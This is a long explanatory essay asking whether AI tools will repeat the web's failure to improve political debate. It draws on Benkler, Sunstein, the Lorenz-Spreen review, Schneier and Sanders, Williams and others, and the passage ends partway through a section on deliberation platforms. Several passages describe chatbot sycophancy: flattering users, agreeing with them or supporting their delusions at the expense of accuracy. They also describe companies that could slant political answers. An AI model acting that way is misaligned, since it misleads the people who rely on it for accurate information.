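# Why the web disappointed hopes for better political debate, and what that suggests about AI

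## What people hoped the web would do, and what AI tools now promise

In the 1990s and 2000s, many politicians, activists and scholars expected the internet, especially the web, to improve democracy. They thought people who had only read newspapers and watched television would publish their own views, look things up for themselves and argue with strangers. By the late 2010s, much of that optimism had gone, and people commonly complained about hostility, falsehood and the power of a few large companies in online politics. Developers and researchers now have similar hopes for artificial intelligence (AI). Some of what the web's enthusiasts predicted came true, so their predictions need to be examined before judging whether the hopes for AI will fail in the same way.

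### Five predictions

Two of the earliest statements of these hopes invoked Athenian democracy. In *The Virtual Community* (1993), Howard Rheingold described an "electronic agora" in which cheap computers and decentralised discussion networks would give citizens some of the media power of politicians and broadcasters. He called the vision "Athens without slaves" and admitted that he had been one of its cheerleaders. The following March, US vice-president Al Gore (1994) told a telecommunications conference in Buenos Aires that a worldwide network would bring "a new Athenian Age of democracy".

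The Athenian image stands for deliberation, in which people give reasons, hear others' reasons and may change their minds before a collective decision. Rheingold drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who used the term "public sphere" for the part of social life where private people meet freely, argue about matters of general interest and so form a public opinion. Habermas thought advertising and public relations had corrupted the public sphere, and online activists hoped to revive it.

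They made at least five separate predictions. The simplest was that more people would speak. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) in anger at a new US law against indecent speech online. He promised that people everywhere would be able to state their beliefs, "no matter how singular", without fear of being silenced. A year later, the US Supreme Court struck down the law's indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU*. The Court was nearly as enthusiastic as Barlow, writing that "any person with a phone line can become a town crier". The legal scholar Yochai Benkler gave the economic reasoning in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). Addressing a national audience through a website or blog cost several orders of magnitude less than through the mass media, so he expected several orders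 of magnitude more speakers. He also thought that people who could publish would start to watch events as possible material for public comment.

Early texts about the web often treated being able to speak as the same thing as being heard. Gore wanted a global conversation in which "everyone who wants can have his or her say", and he discussed at length how to get affordable connections to poor and remote places, but not who would listen. By 2006 researchers had shown that a tiny number of sites received most of the web's links, so Benkler had to address that question. He answered that small groups with a shared interest would sift what their members wrote and pass the best of it up to more widely read sites.

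Benkler's main example came from the 2004 US presidential election. Sinclair, a company whose television stations reached a quarter of US households, planned to replace normal programming on 62 stations with a documentary attacking the Democratic candidate, John Kerry. Nick Davis, who was not a known figure, put up a boycott site on a Monday. By Friday it had drawn 300,000 visitors, and a second new site collected 150,000 signatures. An anonymous contributor to a popular political blog had suggested the boycott's method, and the blog's owner then left the organising to Davis. Benkler granted that one story could not refute the statistics on links. The campaign's participants also already agreed with one another.

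A third prediction was that citizens would know more. Gore proposed connecting every school and library in the world to a "Global Digital Library". Benkler put more weight on the habit of linking to sources than on the amount of information available. Newspaper readers had to trust a reviewer's account of a long report because the paper could not send them the report itself. A blogger could link to it, and the culture of linking was one of "see for yourself". This is a claim about epistemics, or how well a person or a society works out what is true.

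The enthusiasts also expected people to encounter opposing views, though they assumed this more than they argued for it. Gore said, "By opening lines of communication, we open minds." The Supreme Court repeated a lower court's finding that online content was "as diverse as human thought", but that finding described what was available and didn't address what people would choose to read.

The last hope was that governments would respond to citizens. Gore expected the network to promote democracy by "greatly enhancing the participation of citizens in decision-making". He compared citizens to the processors of a parallel computer, each solving a small piece of the problem before the system combines the pieces through votes. Clay Shirky, in *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), expected pressure on governments to come from groups that formed without any organisation behind them. His central claim, quoted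 in a review on the site Spirituality & Practice, was that there had been "a remarkable increase" in people's power to share, cooperate and act together outside traditional institutions. He called such groups "a profound challenge to the status quo", in a passage reproduced in a World Bank blog post on organizing without organizations. He accepted that easier organising would help harmful groups as well. Barlow did not share the hope for responsive government and told governments that they had no sovereignty online and should stay away.

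### The early doubters

In the same book, Rheingold also argued against his own hopes. His example was Prodigy, an online service on which IBM and Sears had reportedly spent a billion dollars. Its business model was to sell advertisers access to subscribers, who paid a low flat fee and saw a strip of advertising at the bottom of the screen. Staff read the public postings and erased offensive ones, which suppressed an outbreak of racist abuse but also open discussion of Prodigy's policies. When subscribers moved to e-mail lists to get round the censors, the company began charging 25 cents for each message beyond thirty a month. Rheingold feared that a few large firms might come to run the whole network this way, and asked why the new medium should be "any less corruptible than previous media".

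The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who could assemble a personal newspaper would filter out views they disliked, and that discussion within like-minded groups would make their views more extreme. The economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson had modelled a similar split in the 1990s. The political scientist Matthew Hindman argued in *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009) that a handful of sites drew most of the audience. Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, argued in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that authoritarian governments could use the internet for propaganda and surveillance as readily as their opponents could use it to organise.

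Benkler had noticed that complaints about fragmentation and concentration conflict, because if nearly everyone reads the same few sites, people are not living in separate worlds. That was a fair reply in 2006, but it weakened once platforms began to personalise their feeds, because one company could then have a huge audience and show each member something different. His other reply has lasted better. He insisted that the web be compared with the mass media that came before it rather than with a utopia in which everyone is a pamphleteer.

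### What happened

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022) made the broadest count of the evidence in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence*. The researchers registered their question and search method in advance, then searched two academic databases for work published before 15 September 2021. They retrieved 3,509 articles, kept 474 after screening titles and abstracts, and added 22 by cross-checking earlier reviews, for a total of 496. For the ten most-studied political outcomes, they recorded 354 associations with digital media use and classed each by whether its direction was good or bad for democracy. "Digital media" covered everything from having an internet connection to using Twitter.

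The results were best for political participation, with most studies linking digital media to more of it, from sharing political messages to protesting under repressive governments. Political knowledge and the variety of news people saw also tended to improve, though less consistently. Some studies found that people learned less because they expected to come across important news without looking for it. The results were worst for trust in institutions, where an overwhelming share of the associations were negative. Clear majorities of studies also linked digital media to more hatred, populism and polarization.

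The kind of polarization that matters most for the quality of debate is affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement over policy. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). To compare results across different scales, they express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers typically vary. If ratings of the other party had an SD of 20 degrees, an effect of 0.1 SD would be a change of two degrees.

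Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues could not report effects in such units because the studies' methods varied too much to average. Their totals therefore show how many findings point each way, but not how much digital media changed anything. Most of the findings are also correlations, and people who spend hours reading politics online may have been angrier, or more active, to begin with.

Only 24 of the articles offered causal evidence. Some reported field experiments, which randomly assign people to different conditions while they use a product as they normally would. In one, researchers in the United States set people's browsers to open on partisan news sites. Participants' political opinions hardly changed, but their trust in the mainstream media fell and stayed lower. Other studies used outside events that changed internet access for only some people. Overall, the causal findings pointed in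 the same direction as the correlations, with participation, knowledge and polarization rising and trust falling. Results varied for exposure to the other side. Opposing views on Twitter increased polarization in one experiment, while news from the other side on Facebook reduced affective polarization in another.

Results also depended on the country. Most of the beneficial findings came from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and most of the harmful ones from Europe and the United States. Under an authoritarian government, it is not always clear whether an effect is beneficial or harmful. Unrestricted internet access lowered trust in the political system in authoritarian parts of Asia, and in Malaysia internet exposure reduced support for an authoritarian, populist government. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues left readers to decide whether such a loss of trust was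 a harm. But in Russia, social media increased xenophobic violence, though only where nationalist feeling was already strong. The evidence also has large gaps. Their search found no causal studies of participation in authoritarian states in Africa or the Middle East.

The overall count may overstate the benefits, because results were less favourable in studies that shared their data. Among studies of outcomes such as participation, knowledge and trust, those with open data reported 19 beneficial associations and 14 harmful ones, while those without it reported 103 and 33. The open-data group is small, however, and the difference may reflect the kinds of survey involved.

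Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025) repeated the review in *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*. They found a few minor coding errors that did not affect the main results, then screened 2,567 papers in a search running to March 2024 and added 110. The pattern was the same with these papers included. In *The evidence is piling up*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the original authors work, Lisa Oswald described the growing evidence as correlational and said the urgent question was still "What causes what?" Repeating the count with the same method makes it less likely that the pattern came from coding errors, but it cannot show whether the correlations are causal.

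The record on the five predictions is mixed. More people did take part in politics, but the evidence on whether they express their opinions more freely is split, partly because people keep quiet online when they think their view is unpopular. Citizens probably learned somewhat more, with large differences between groups and platforms. Whether people encountered more opposing views depends on the measure, since social media and search engines widened the range of news people saw, but users' networks of contacts, particularly on Twitter, clustered by ideology. The review cannot settle whether more people were heard, because it did not measure how attention was distributed, or whether governments responded, because it left out institutions and changes in policy.

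The most consistent harms, lost trust and greater hostility, can occur even when these predictions come true. A citizen can speak more, know more and meet more opponents, and still end up disliking those opponents and distrusting the government. Benkler is right to compare the web with the mass media, but the data for that comparison do not exist for several of these outcomes. Nobody measured hate speech or the political mix of friendships offline on a comparable scale, so it is hard to say how much worse these harms are than before the web.

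### Three kinds of AI tool

Most of the AI tools that now inspire similar hopes use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The tools differ in what they offer citizens.

The most familiar AI tools are general assistants, or chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. People can ask them about any subject, including politics, in ordinary language. A voter can ask what a ballot measure would change, request the best argument against it, and follow up on anything unclear. As with the web, the hope is that citizens will know more. But the web reader Benkler described followed links and judged the sources, while an assistant writes a single answer, and its reader may see no need to open any links it includes.

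AI mediators summarise the views of a group's members, draft common statements or guide the discussion. Researchers at Google DeepMind built one called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher on whom Rheingold relied. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, and the system drafts statements that it predicts the group will endorse. The members criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it. AI mediators might allow more people to be heard, since a skilled human facilitator can work with only one group at a time. As with Gore's online participation, people in power may not act on the result.

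Other tools check or re-rank what people read elsewhere. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that uses an LLM to spot posts on X, formerly Twitter, that express hostility towards political opponents, and then moves those posts up or down the user's feed. Some designs use bridging, which favours content that gets good ratings from people who usually disagree. The makers of these tools want users to see opposing views expressed with less hostility, and in some cases to see a correction beside a false claim.

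### Three ways the hopes could fail again

Explanations of the web's failures tend to come down to three mechanisms, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI.

Engagement incentives come from the business model that Rheingold saw in Prodigy. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so large platforms adopted engagement ranking, which orders posts by the clicks, replies, shares or viewing time they are predicted to get. Posts that hold attention can be false or unfair. Users may likewise prefer a chatbot that tells them they are right, which raises the worry of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

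Sunstein worried about selective exposure, which means choosing information that agrees with what you already believe. People can do this without advertisers or algorithms, so changing the business model would not eliminate it. AI users could do the same by picking an assistant whose politics they agree with, or by asking for arguments on only one side.

Elite capture happens when a small group with money, skill or control steers an arrangement meant to serve everyone toward its own ends. On the web, the group might be the owners of a platform or the well-educated writers whose blogs people actually read. With AI, it might be the few companies that train the leading models, or a government able to pressure them. Gore thought new technology would stop a few networks from controlling what people could find out, but only if governments kept the market open to new entrants.

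## Two reasons to expect the web's failure to recur

People who expect AI to repeat the web's disappointments disagree about what went wrong the first time, and so about what to fix. Some blame a handful of companies, which took over an open network and redesigned it to sell advertising. If they are right, a chatbot with another source of income might avoid the problem. Others think the technology mattered less than its users, because parties, lobbies and ordinary citizens mostly did online what they already did elsewhere. If most people never had much appetite for careful debate, even a chatbot without advertising will face the same public as the web did.

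### Incentives and control

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that AI shares five features of social media that they thought had harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization.

The features reinforce one another. Advertising came to the web "more by accident than anything else", because early users had no easy way to pay a tiny sum for a page and expected to read it for free. Because the platforms depended on advertising, they ranked content by engagement, which helped attacks on political opponents go viral. Advertisers also pay to reach particular people, so the platforms gathered data about everyone. Consumer Reports found that more than 2,200 companies were tracking a typical Facebook user on Facebook's behalf.

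Users who disliked the result found it hard to leave because they would have had to leave behind their friends, photographs and old posts. Each new member also made a network more useful to the others, which helped a few firms to dominate. Drawing on the writer Cory Doctorow, Schneier and Sanders argue that dominant platforms then exploit their users for the benefit of business customers, and later take the value back from those customers for themselves.

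The web began as an open network where anyone could publish. Users then gathered on a few sites, which came to depend on revenue from attention, and their owners designed them to increase that revenue. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) identify 2006 as a turning point, when Facebook, until then a service for students at certain universities, opened to the public. Millions signed up for a free product that made money only from their attention and personal data. By late 2025, about half of Americans used AI every day, mostly through free products from a few large or venture-backed companies. Sanders and Schneier wrote that these companies had "every incentive to follow the same path".

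Advertising could do more harm in a chatbot than in a feed. Many people have learned to scroll past advertisements in search results, but they can't easily tell whether an assistant recommended a product because it was the best answer or because the manufacturer paid. They would have the same difficulty with a political message. An assistant that manages someone's diary and correspondence also collects far more information about that person than a search engine does, and people may trust it as they would a friend.

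The parallel is weaker for virality, because a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. Schneier and Sanders's examples are of AI-written material spreading on existing social networks, such as a group of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that someone appeared to be running with ChatGPT. Such accounts make social media worse, but they don't show that chatbots share its faults. Lock-in also works differently. People who leave Facebook can't take their friends along, but an assistant works just as well for someone whose friends use another one. Users are instead tied to an assistant by its stored information about their habits and preferences. Legislators could make switching easier by requiring companies to let people take this information to a competitor, as Sanders and Schneier propose.

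They do not think the outcome is settled. They want governments to enforce competition law, restrict advertising in AI products and build public alternatives like Apertus, a publicly developed Swiss model that anyone can use for free. In all these proposals, they assume that different owners or sources of revenue would produce noticeably better tools.

Konstantinos Komaitis, who worked on internet policy for many years, is much gloomier. *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (Komaitis, 2026) starts with TCP/IP and HTTP, the rules computers use to exchange data and web pages. No company owned these rules, and they applied equally to every user. People could publish without permission, build a rival service or leave one they disliked. The most powerful AI systems, by contrast, need huge private datasets, specialised chips and expert staff. Few companies can afford these, and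 several of those companies already run the cloud services, search engines and social networks that other people depend on. As employers, banks and welfare agencies adopt AI, refusing to use it becomes impractical.

Komaitis accepts that the open internet did not protect democracy, but he uses this as an argument against AI. He says the web failed "despite" its open design, and that even when the web was at its worst, whistleblowers could still publish and activists could still organise. He reasons that if an open network could not withstand capture, a closed one has almost no chance. He puts the probability that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively zero".

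His account of how control over AI is concentrated is more convincing than that number, but he compares the internet's protocols with AI's commercial products, and today's assistants look much less unusual beside Facebook than beside HTTP. He also mentions open-source models, which people can inspect, change and run on their own machines, though he calls them exceptions. He ends by recommending interoperability, public funding and cooperative ownership, which would be pointless if the chance of success were zero. *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, Who Does It Serve*, also from Tech Policy Press, gives a similar history of companies spoiling the web and now doing the same with AI, but treats the outcome as a choice people will make over the next ten years.

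### Politics as usual

The idea that technology mostly reinforces existing politics is older than the web. In a 1982 study of computing in American local government, James Danziger and three colleagues found that officials who already had power shaped computer systems in ways that preserved it. They called computing a "conservative technology". In *Real-Time Politics*, Agre (2002) traced later research on the internet back to this work and called its approach the reinforcement model. Researchers who used this model asked whether a new technology had fixed a basic fault in democracy, usually unequal participation, and found that it had not.

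The political scientists Michael Margolis and David Resnick gave the best-known statement of this view for the web in *Politics as Usual* (2000). They argued that politics online would come to resemble politics offline. Their first chapter is called "The Normalization of Cyberspace", and other scholars came to call their argument the normalization hypothesis. According to the publisher's summary, the internet could become "just another purveyor of ignored information".

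New political parties offered a good test, because cheap websites and e-mail should have helped them more than anyone. Margolis, Resnick and Levy found that the major parties dominated and the minor ones struggled (*Major Parties Dominate, Minor Parties Struggle*). A small party could publish as easily as a large one, but that did not give it a familiar name or a network of supporters. Agre argued that power in markets and politics generally depends on more than the technical ability to exchange data on a network.

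Agre preferred what he called an amplification model. He wrote that the internet "changes nothing on its own" but strengthens forces already at work, which can then change a good deal. His example was opinion research. As it became cheaper, American candidates could aim more precisely at voters in the middle, which tended to make elections closer. But parties that controlled redistricting could use the same research to create safe seats, which made most congressional elections less competitive. The technology strengthened both tendencies, and the result depended on which was stronger to begin with.

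Reinforcement is a bolder claim than amplification because, under it, the balance of power would stay roughly where it was. Amplification allows for almost any outcome, which makes it more realistic and much harder to prove wrong. The web's record does not fit reinforcement very well, since political participation rose and trust in institutions fell in many of the studies that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed. Wright, in *Politics as usual*, a 2012 article that reused the book's title, complained that the choice between "revolution" and "normalization" had distorted research on political conversation online.

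The digital politics scholar David Karpf (2019) argued in *The Internet and Engaged Citizenship* that many projects to improve democracy online had failed because of a "field of dreams fallacy". Their founders assumed that citizens were waiting for a good enough platform, like the farmer in the film who builds a baseball field in the belief that players will come. Americans Elect, for example, spent more than $9 million on an online platform to choose a centrist candidate for the 2012 US presidential election. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman predicted that it would break open the two-party system, but it closed in spring 2012 without finding a credible candidate who could attract support.

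Santa Monica, California, set up a Public Electronic Network before the web existed. Residents could discuss local affairs and write to elected officials from home or twenty public terminals. About 5 percent of them registered, including several hundred homeless people, one of whom said others on the network had treated him as an equal. Within a few years, though, fewer than 1 percent of residents took part in a given month, and the discussions had turned hostile. Karpf concluded that the internet reveals people's preferences rather than creating them. Very few Americans want to discuss public affairs routinely, so he advised designers to assume demand is low.

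Residents may instead have stopped using Santa Monica's network because it was purely advisory and nothing they said affected a decision. An extract from the 2026 book *Reboot*, published by The Living Library, makes the same point about Brazil, where participation became meaningful only when officials connected it to decisions. On this reading, what was missing was a government able to listen, and AI could help by sorting and summarising what citizens submit. Karpf partly agrees, since he sees promise in local schemes that let citizens decide how to spend public money. A platform can fail for either reason, and counting failed platforms does not show which was more common.

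Karpf's own examples also show that many people will take part in some kinds of politics, such as protest. Several million people joined the Women's March in January 2017, which began with a Facebook post. Indivisible, a network of thousands of local groups opposed to Donald Trump, began as a 23-page handbook in a shared online document. Karpf noted that the internet served the National Rifle Association and its gun-control opponents equally well, but did much less to bring them together to reason with each other. Protest movements also found it easier to stop a policy than to pass one.

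Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, apply the reinforcement argument to AI. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news even when AI is widely used. A chatbot that explains a ballot measure perfectly has no effect on someone who never asks about it. They also think it will remain difficult to change public opinion durably and on a large scale. These predictions give reason to doubt both fears of mass manipulation and hopes of a better-informed public.

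Nyhan and colleagues make two exceptions. AI could matter a great deal to groups that previously lacked the staff to produce material or monitor what others said, and governments that control the development of AI could build their preferred account of events into the models. Both exceptions concern who can produce and control information, so they bring Nyhan and colleagues close to Komaitis, although Nyhan and colleagues expect less change in how most people think.

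### What people want from politics

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object to the picture of democracy behind many AI projects. In that picture, a representative group of citizens, often chosen at random, set their interests aside, reason together, reach a conclusion and then disband. When OpenAI invited proposals for democratic ways to decide how its models should behave, it described a similar process, in which "a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions", deliberate and decide. The blog post *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* calls that description "too anodyne".

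Farrell and Han follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that a public forms when people recognise a shared problem and organise to deal with it. Its members work out what they want partly by acting together, and they accept defeats because they expect to bargain again. One of Farrell and Han's examples is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota whose members include churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers. The US Supreme Court's decision in 2022 to end the constitutional right to abortion enraged the coalition's progressive Christians, but its Muslim groups supported the ruling. The coalition stayed together, and the next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation. Farrell and Han credit years of regular meetings in which the leaders had practised negotiating with one another.

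An AI mediator might have found a statement on abortion that both sides could sign, but it would not have given them those years of dealing with one another, or a reason to stay when they still disagreed. Farrell and Han think one such tool, the Habermas Machine, might help organised groups with conflicting interests find common ground. They object to treating a well-run discussion as a replacement for parties and movements. Unlike Margolis and Resnick, they do not predict that politics will stay the same. AI could weaken a party, for example, if its campaign staff used it to send each voter a tailored message instead of building local branches.

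Dan Williams, a philosopher, makes a harsher argument about demand in Public Seminar's *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025). He thinks social media's most important effect was to democratise public debate, whereas people who blame algorithms treat it as a broken technology that spreads bad ideas to a public that would otherwise reject them. Editors and broadcasters used to exclude many popular opinions, some merely conservative and others bigoted or absurd. Social media let people express those opinions and find others who shared them. Williams cites research by Joe Uscinski and others suggesting that conspiracy theories are no more widespread than they used to be. He also cites Laurenz Guenther's work on Europe, which found that average voters differed from members of parliament on cultural issues as much as conservative members differed from socialist ones. He thinks right-wing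 populism gained from social media because many voters already agreed with it and the older media had kept it out.

Williams thinks that most of the blame lies with the audience. If everyone wanted sober analysis, a feed that maximised engagement would be full of it. He is not defending the platforms, though. He dislikes much of what social media revealed, worries about where populism is heading, and grants that the platforms' algorithms make popular content worse than it would otherwise be.

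This gives technology a smaller role than his own evidence supports. Williams says that social media "normalized" views by showing audiences and politicians how many people held them. If that made people bolder in expressing those views, or politicians readier to adopt them, social media changed politics as well as revealing it. People also don't see a fair sample of opinion online. Karpf describes organised trolls who promote extreme positions they barely believe, and automated accounts that make a position look more popular than it is. *The Leviathan, the Hand, and the Maelstrom*, which also criticises Williams, treats social media and the smartphone together as a new institution. Institutions shape what people want, so the preferences people form while using social media can't be evidence that it merely reflects them.

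Still, if Williams is mostly right about demand, better AI tools would not remove people's taste for bad arguments. If one assistant gave fair and accurate answers about immigration, users who wanted someone to blame would turn to another assistant or to their feeds. A browser extension that hides hostile posts would help the people who install it, but they may be the ones least drawn to hostility. Williams has since become more hopeful about LLMs, but anyone with such hopes has to explain why people would keep using a tool that contradicts them.

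### How evidence could separate the two arguments

A good deal of evidence fits both arguments. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments from the largest political forum on Reddit, a discussion site. They found that after ChatGPT was released, liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative, although the emotional effect was moderating. The researchers attributed the ideological shift to comments written with ChatGPT, which tended to echo the post they were answering. People may have been using a new tool to say what their side already thought, or a company may have built a product that agrees with its users because agreement keeps them coming back. Either explanation would account for the shift, so the shift isn't evidence for one over the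 other.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more useful. If engagement ranking caused much of the hostility online, then reordering people's feeds should reduce the hostility they see and, after a while, the hostility they feel toward their opponents. If Williams is right, their attitudes should barely move, and many should go looking for what the new feed left out. Several research teams have run such experiments on social media. The equivalent for AI is to compare assistants that are funded in different ways. Schneier and Sanders would expect a public or subscription-funded assistant to flatter its users less than one that sells advertising. If the cause is users' tastes, every company that has to compete for users will face pressure to flatter them, whatever its source of income.

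Another test is how many people use tools built for deliberation. The case against the companies gives no reason to expect that a well-designed public platform without advertising would go unused. Karpf would expect it to attract few people, most of them already active in politics. People might also stay away because a platform has no influence, so researchers would need to compare platforms whose results bind officials with similar ones whose results do not. If few citizens use even the binding platforms, the problem is low demand.

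The same product can also have different effects in different countries. A platform's effects should be broadly similar wherever the company offers it if they depend mainly on its design, but should vary with the country if they depend mainly on existing politics. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found most of the benefits in emerging democracies and most of the harms in Europe and the United States. This supports the reinforcement argument, but only weakly, because the studies in different countries often looked at different technologies.

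## Two reasons to expect AI tools to do better

People who expect AI to repeat the web's failure assume that the two are alike in the ways that matter. Some who disagree think a chatbot is a different kind of medium from social media and will push public opinion in the opposite direction. Others think Facebook and Twitter handled political discussion badly because nobody had designed them for it, and that AI makes it affordable to run platforms designed for that purpose.

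### Converging and diverging media

In January 2026 a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Elon Musk, the owner of X, claimed that she had "tried to run people over". A user asked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's own company, whether video of the shooting supported this, and Grok contradicted Musk. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews noted that the leading models from other companies answered such questions similarly. He took this as a sign that chatbots might undo some of the damage social media did to people's shared sense of the facts.

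Matthews calls a communication technology "diverging" if its spread drives people's pictures of reality apart, and "converging" if it brings them closer. The printing press was diverging because it let Protestants spread their ideas more widely than earlier dissenters could, and let scholars compare texts and see where they conflicted. His modern example is social media, where two family members can open the same app and find contradictory accounts of the same event.

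American network television was a converging technology. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the television sets in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. With only two rivals, each network did best by aiming at the same broad audience, whereas a channel with dozens of rivals can gain by being different. All three networks also relied on politicians, diplomats and other official sources, so their coverage was similar.

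Matthews groups LLMs with television for two reasons. Companies train them on very similar text, and a model behaves in basically the same way for everyone until a user gives it instructions or background. A social media feed, by contrast, is tailored to each user. He cites an OpenAI study that found about half of ChatGPT use is asking for information, and he thinks most people ask without much preparation.

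Matthews has doubts about both the comparison and the prediction. The television consensus was narrow, and the networks passed it on whether or not it was right. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later Smith could have said the same things without trouble, because opinion in the country and its newsrooms had moved. Matthews worries even more about sycophancy, since a chatbot that supports a user's delusions gives that person a very different reality from everyone else's. He suspects this happens to a minority of users after long conversations, and that the threat of large damages will push companies to prevent it, but he admits he doesn't know.

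Another weakness of the comparison is that a television network could not broadcast a different bulletin to each household, whereas an AI company can easily give each user a different answer. If companies use what assistants store about users to shape political answers, the similarity of the underlying models will matter much less.

### The commercial case for accuracy

Dan Williams, who blamed the public's tastes for much of what went wrong on social media, developed Matthews's idea in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). He calls LLMs "a technocratising force" that will "shift influence back towards expert opinion", after social media moved it towards ordinary people (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

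Williams compares chatbots with the "intelligence bureaus" proposed about a century ago by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, which would gather facts scientifically and explain them to citizens and officials. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya's summary of the essay, Williams thinks AI companies have built something like these bureaus while pursuing profit rather than Lippmann's ideal.

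Experts have always been able to publish their views, so Williams has to explain why people would accept from a chatbot what they reject from a professor. One answer is that a chatbot can immediately respond to a person's particular objection, and to many more after it, without getting tired or rude. Another is that being corrected by a human expert can feel like a loss of status, especially in front of other people. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that conversations with chatbots are usually private, so users can change their minds without losing face. In a 2024 experiment, some believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds after debating a chatbot.

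Companies have a commercial reason to build chatbots that tell people things they don't want to hear. A false post costs a social media company nothing and earns it money if people keep looking. AI companies, by contrast, hope to make their largest profits by selling expert-level help, and a law firm won't pay for a model that invents cases. Williams adds that false or dangerous answers expose a company to lawsuits and damage its reputation.

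The columnist Richard Hanania (2026) argues that ordinary customers also pay for AI because they want accurate information. He doubts that partisan chatbots have much of a market, because most people ignore politics when they choose a product. In 2021 conservative influencers promoted a $500 "Freedom Phone" as an escape from the big technology companies, but it turned out to be a rebranded Chinese phone that normally sold for $119. He says a conservative alternative to Amazon attracted almost nobody.

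This argument is strongest for answers that customers can check. A lawyer will eventually discover an invented case, and a programmer will notice code that doesn't run, but their work won't show them whether the model is fair about immigration. A company could therefore sell a model that is reliable on contracts but slanted or flattering on politics. The article in Vox argues that this is hard to do, because biasing one part of a model's behaviour tends to damage the rest. When Musk's company tried to make Grok less "woke" in 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and the company retreated. But Hanania says Grok still has a subtle right-wing tilt, so it seems a model can be modestly biased and still useful.

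A company also wouldn't need to advertise its chatbot as biased. Hanania himself observes that partisan commentators present themselves as simply telling the truth, and a flattering chatbot could succeed in the same way. Many people also use the free versions, so the argument about paying customers applies to them only if they get the same model with the same behaviour. Vox grants that a company losing the competition for business customers might pursue engagement instead, as YouTube and Facebook did.

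In quotations published by Hvylya, Williams calls his argument "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own extensive use of LLMs. He expects an effect only "at the margin", because most people pay little attention to politics. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism much more than any change in the information environment.

Matthews and Williams both compare chatbots with social media, which suits some users better than others. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that researchers should judge a flattering chatbot against whatever it replaces. Someone who used to settle political questions by reading strangers on X may be better informed after switching even to a mediocre assistant, but someone who gives up a good newspaper for it may not be. Newspapers also supply much of chatbots' information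 about current events, and Vox warns that chatbots are already taking revenue from the organisations that do the reporting.

### Experts and the public

Even if Williams is right about all this, a chatbot that gives everyone the expert view would help mainly with one of the early enthusiasts' five hopes, a better-informed public. It would give experts more influence without giving citizens a larger audience for their own opinions, so it would not necessarily make politics more democratic.

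Roper objects that society would exchange one set of gatekeepers for another, because a few companies own the leading models and have less interest than a newspaper in holding the powerful to account. A reader commenting on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) similarly argued that censorship is easier when models run in a company's data centre than on people's own computers.

Williams's earlier essay, *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, makes this objection harder for him to dismiss. He argued there that populism gained because the older media had shut out popular opinions. If he was right, chatbots that bring back the experts' influence could bring back the resentment too. Williams accepts part of this. He writes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", and that chatbots that all lean the same way could reduce the variety of views in society. An honest mistake by experts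 would then be harder to notice and correct.

Expert opinion also differs from the political centre, although the two are easy to confuse. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch found that popular chatbots nudged people away from extreme positions. That is good if the extreme positions are false. But on climate change, broadcasters who sought a middle position between scientists and lobbyists misled their audiences, and a chatbot that did the same would be moderate but inaccurate.

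Lionel Page expects almost the reverse of what Williams does. He argues in *Power to the laypeople!* (2026) that AI reduces the authority of experts because ordinary people can question them on more equal terms. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and often implied that his status was enough to dismiss his critics. The two predictions are compatible if expert knowledge can gain influence while individual experts lose authority. A patient who used a chatbot to check Raoult's claims would rely more on published research and less on Raoult. *AI and democracy* (2026) applies Page's idea to politicians, whose claims and past statements citizens could easily check. That would help voters hold a government to account, which is closer to what the enthusiasts of the 1990s wanted. Page also describes a second scenario that looks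 more like George Orwell's *1984*.

### Platforms that nobody built for deliberation

The second hopeful view depends less on what companies choose to sell. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, accept most of the case against social media but still see hope for online deliberation. The large platforms were built to connect people and hold their attention, so their failure is weak evidence about platforms built for another purpose.

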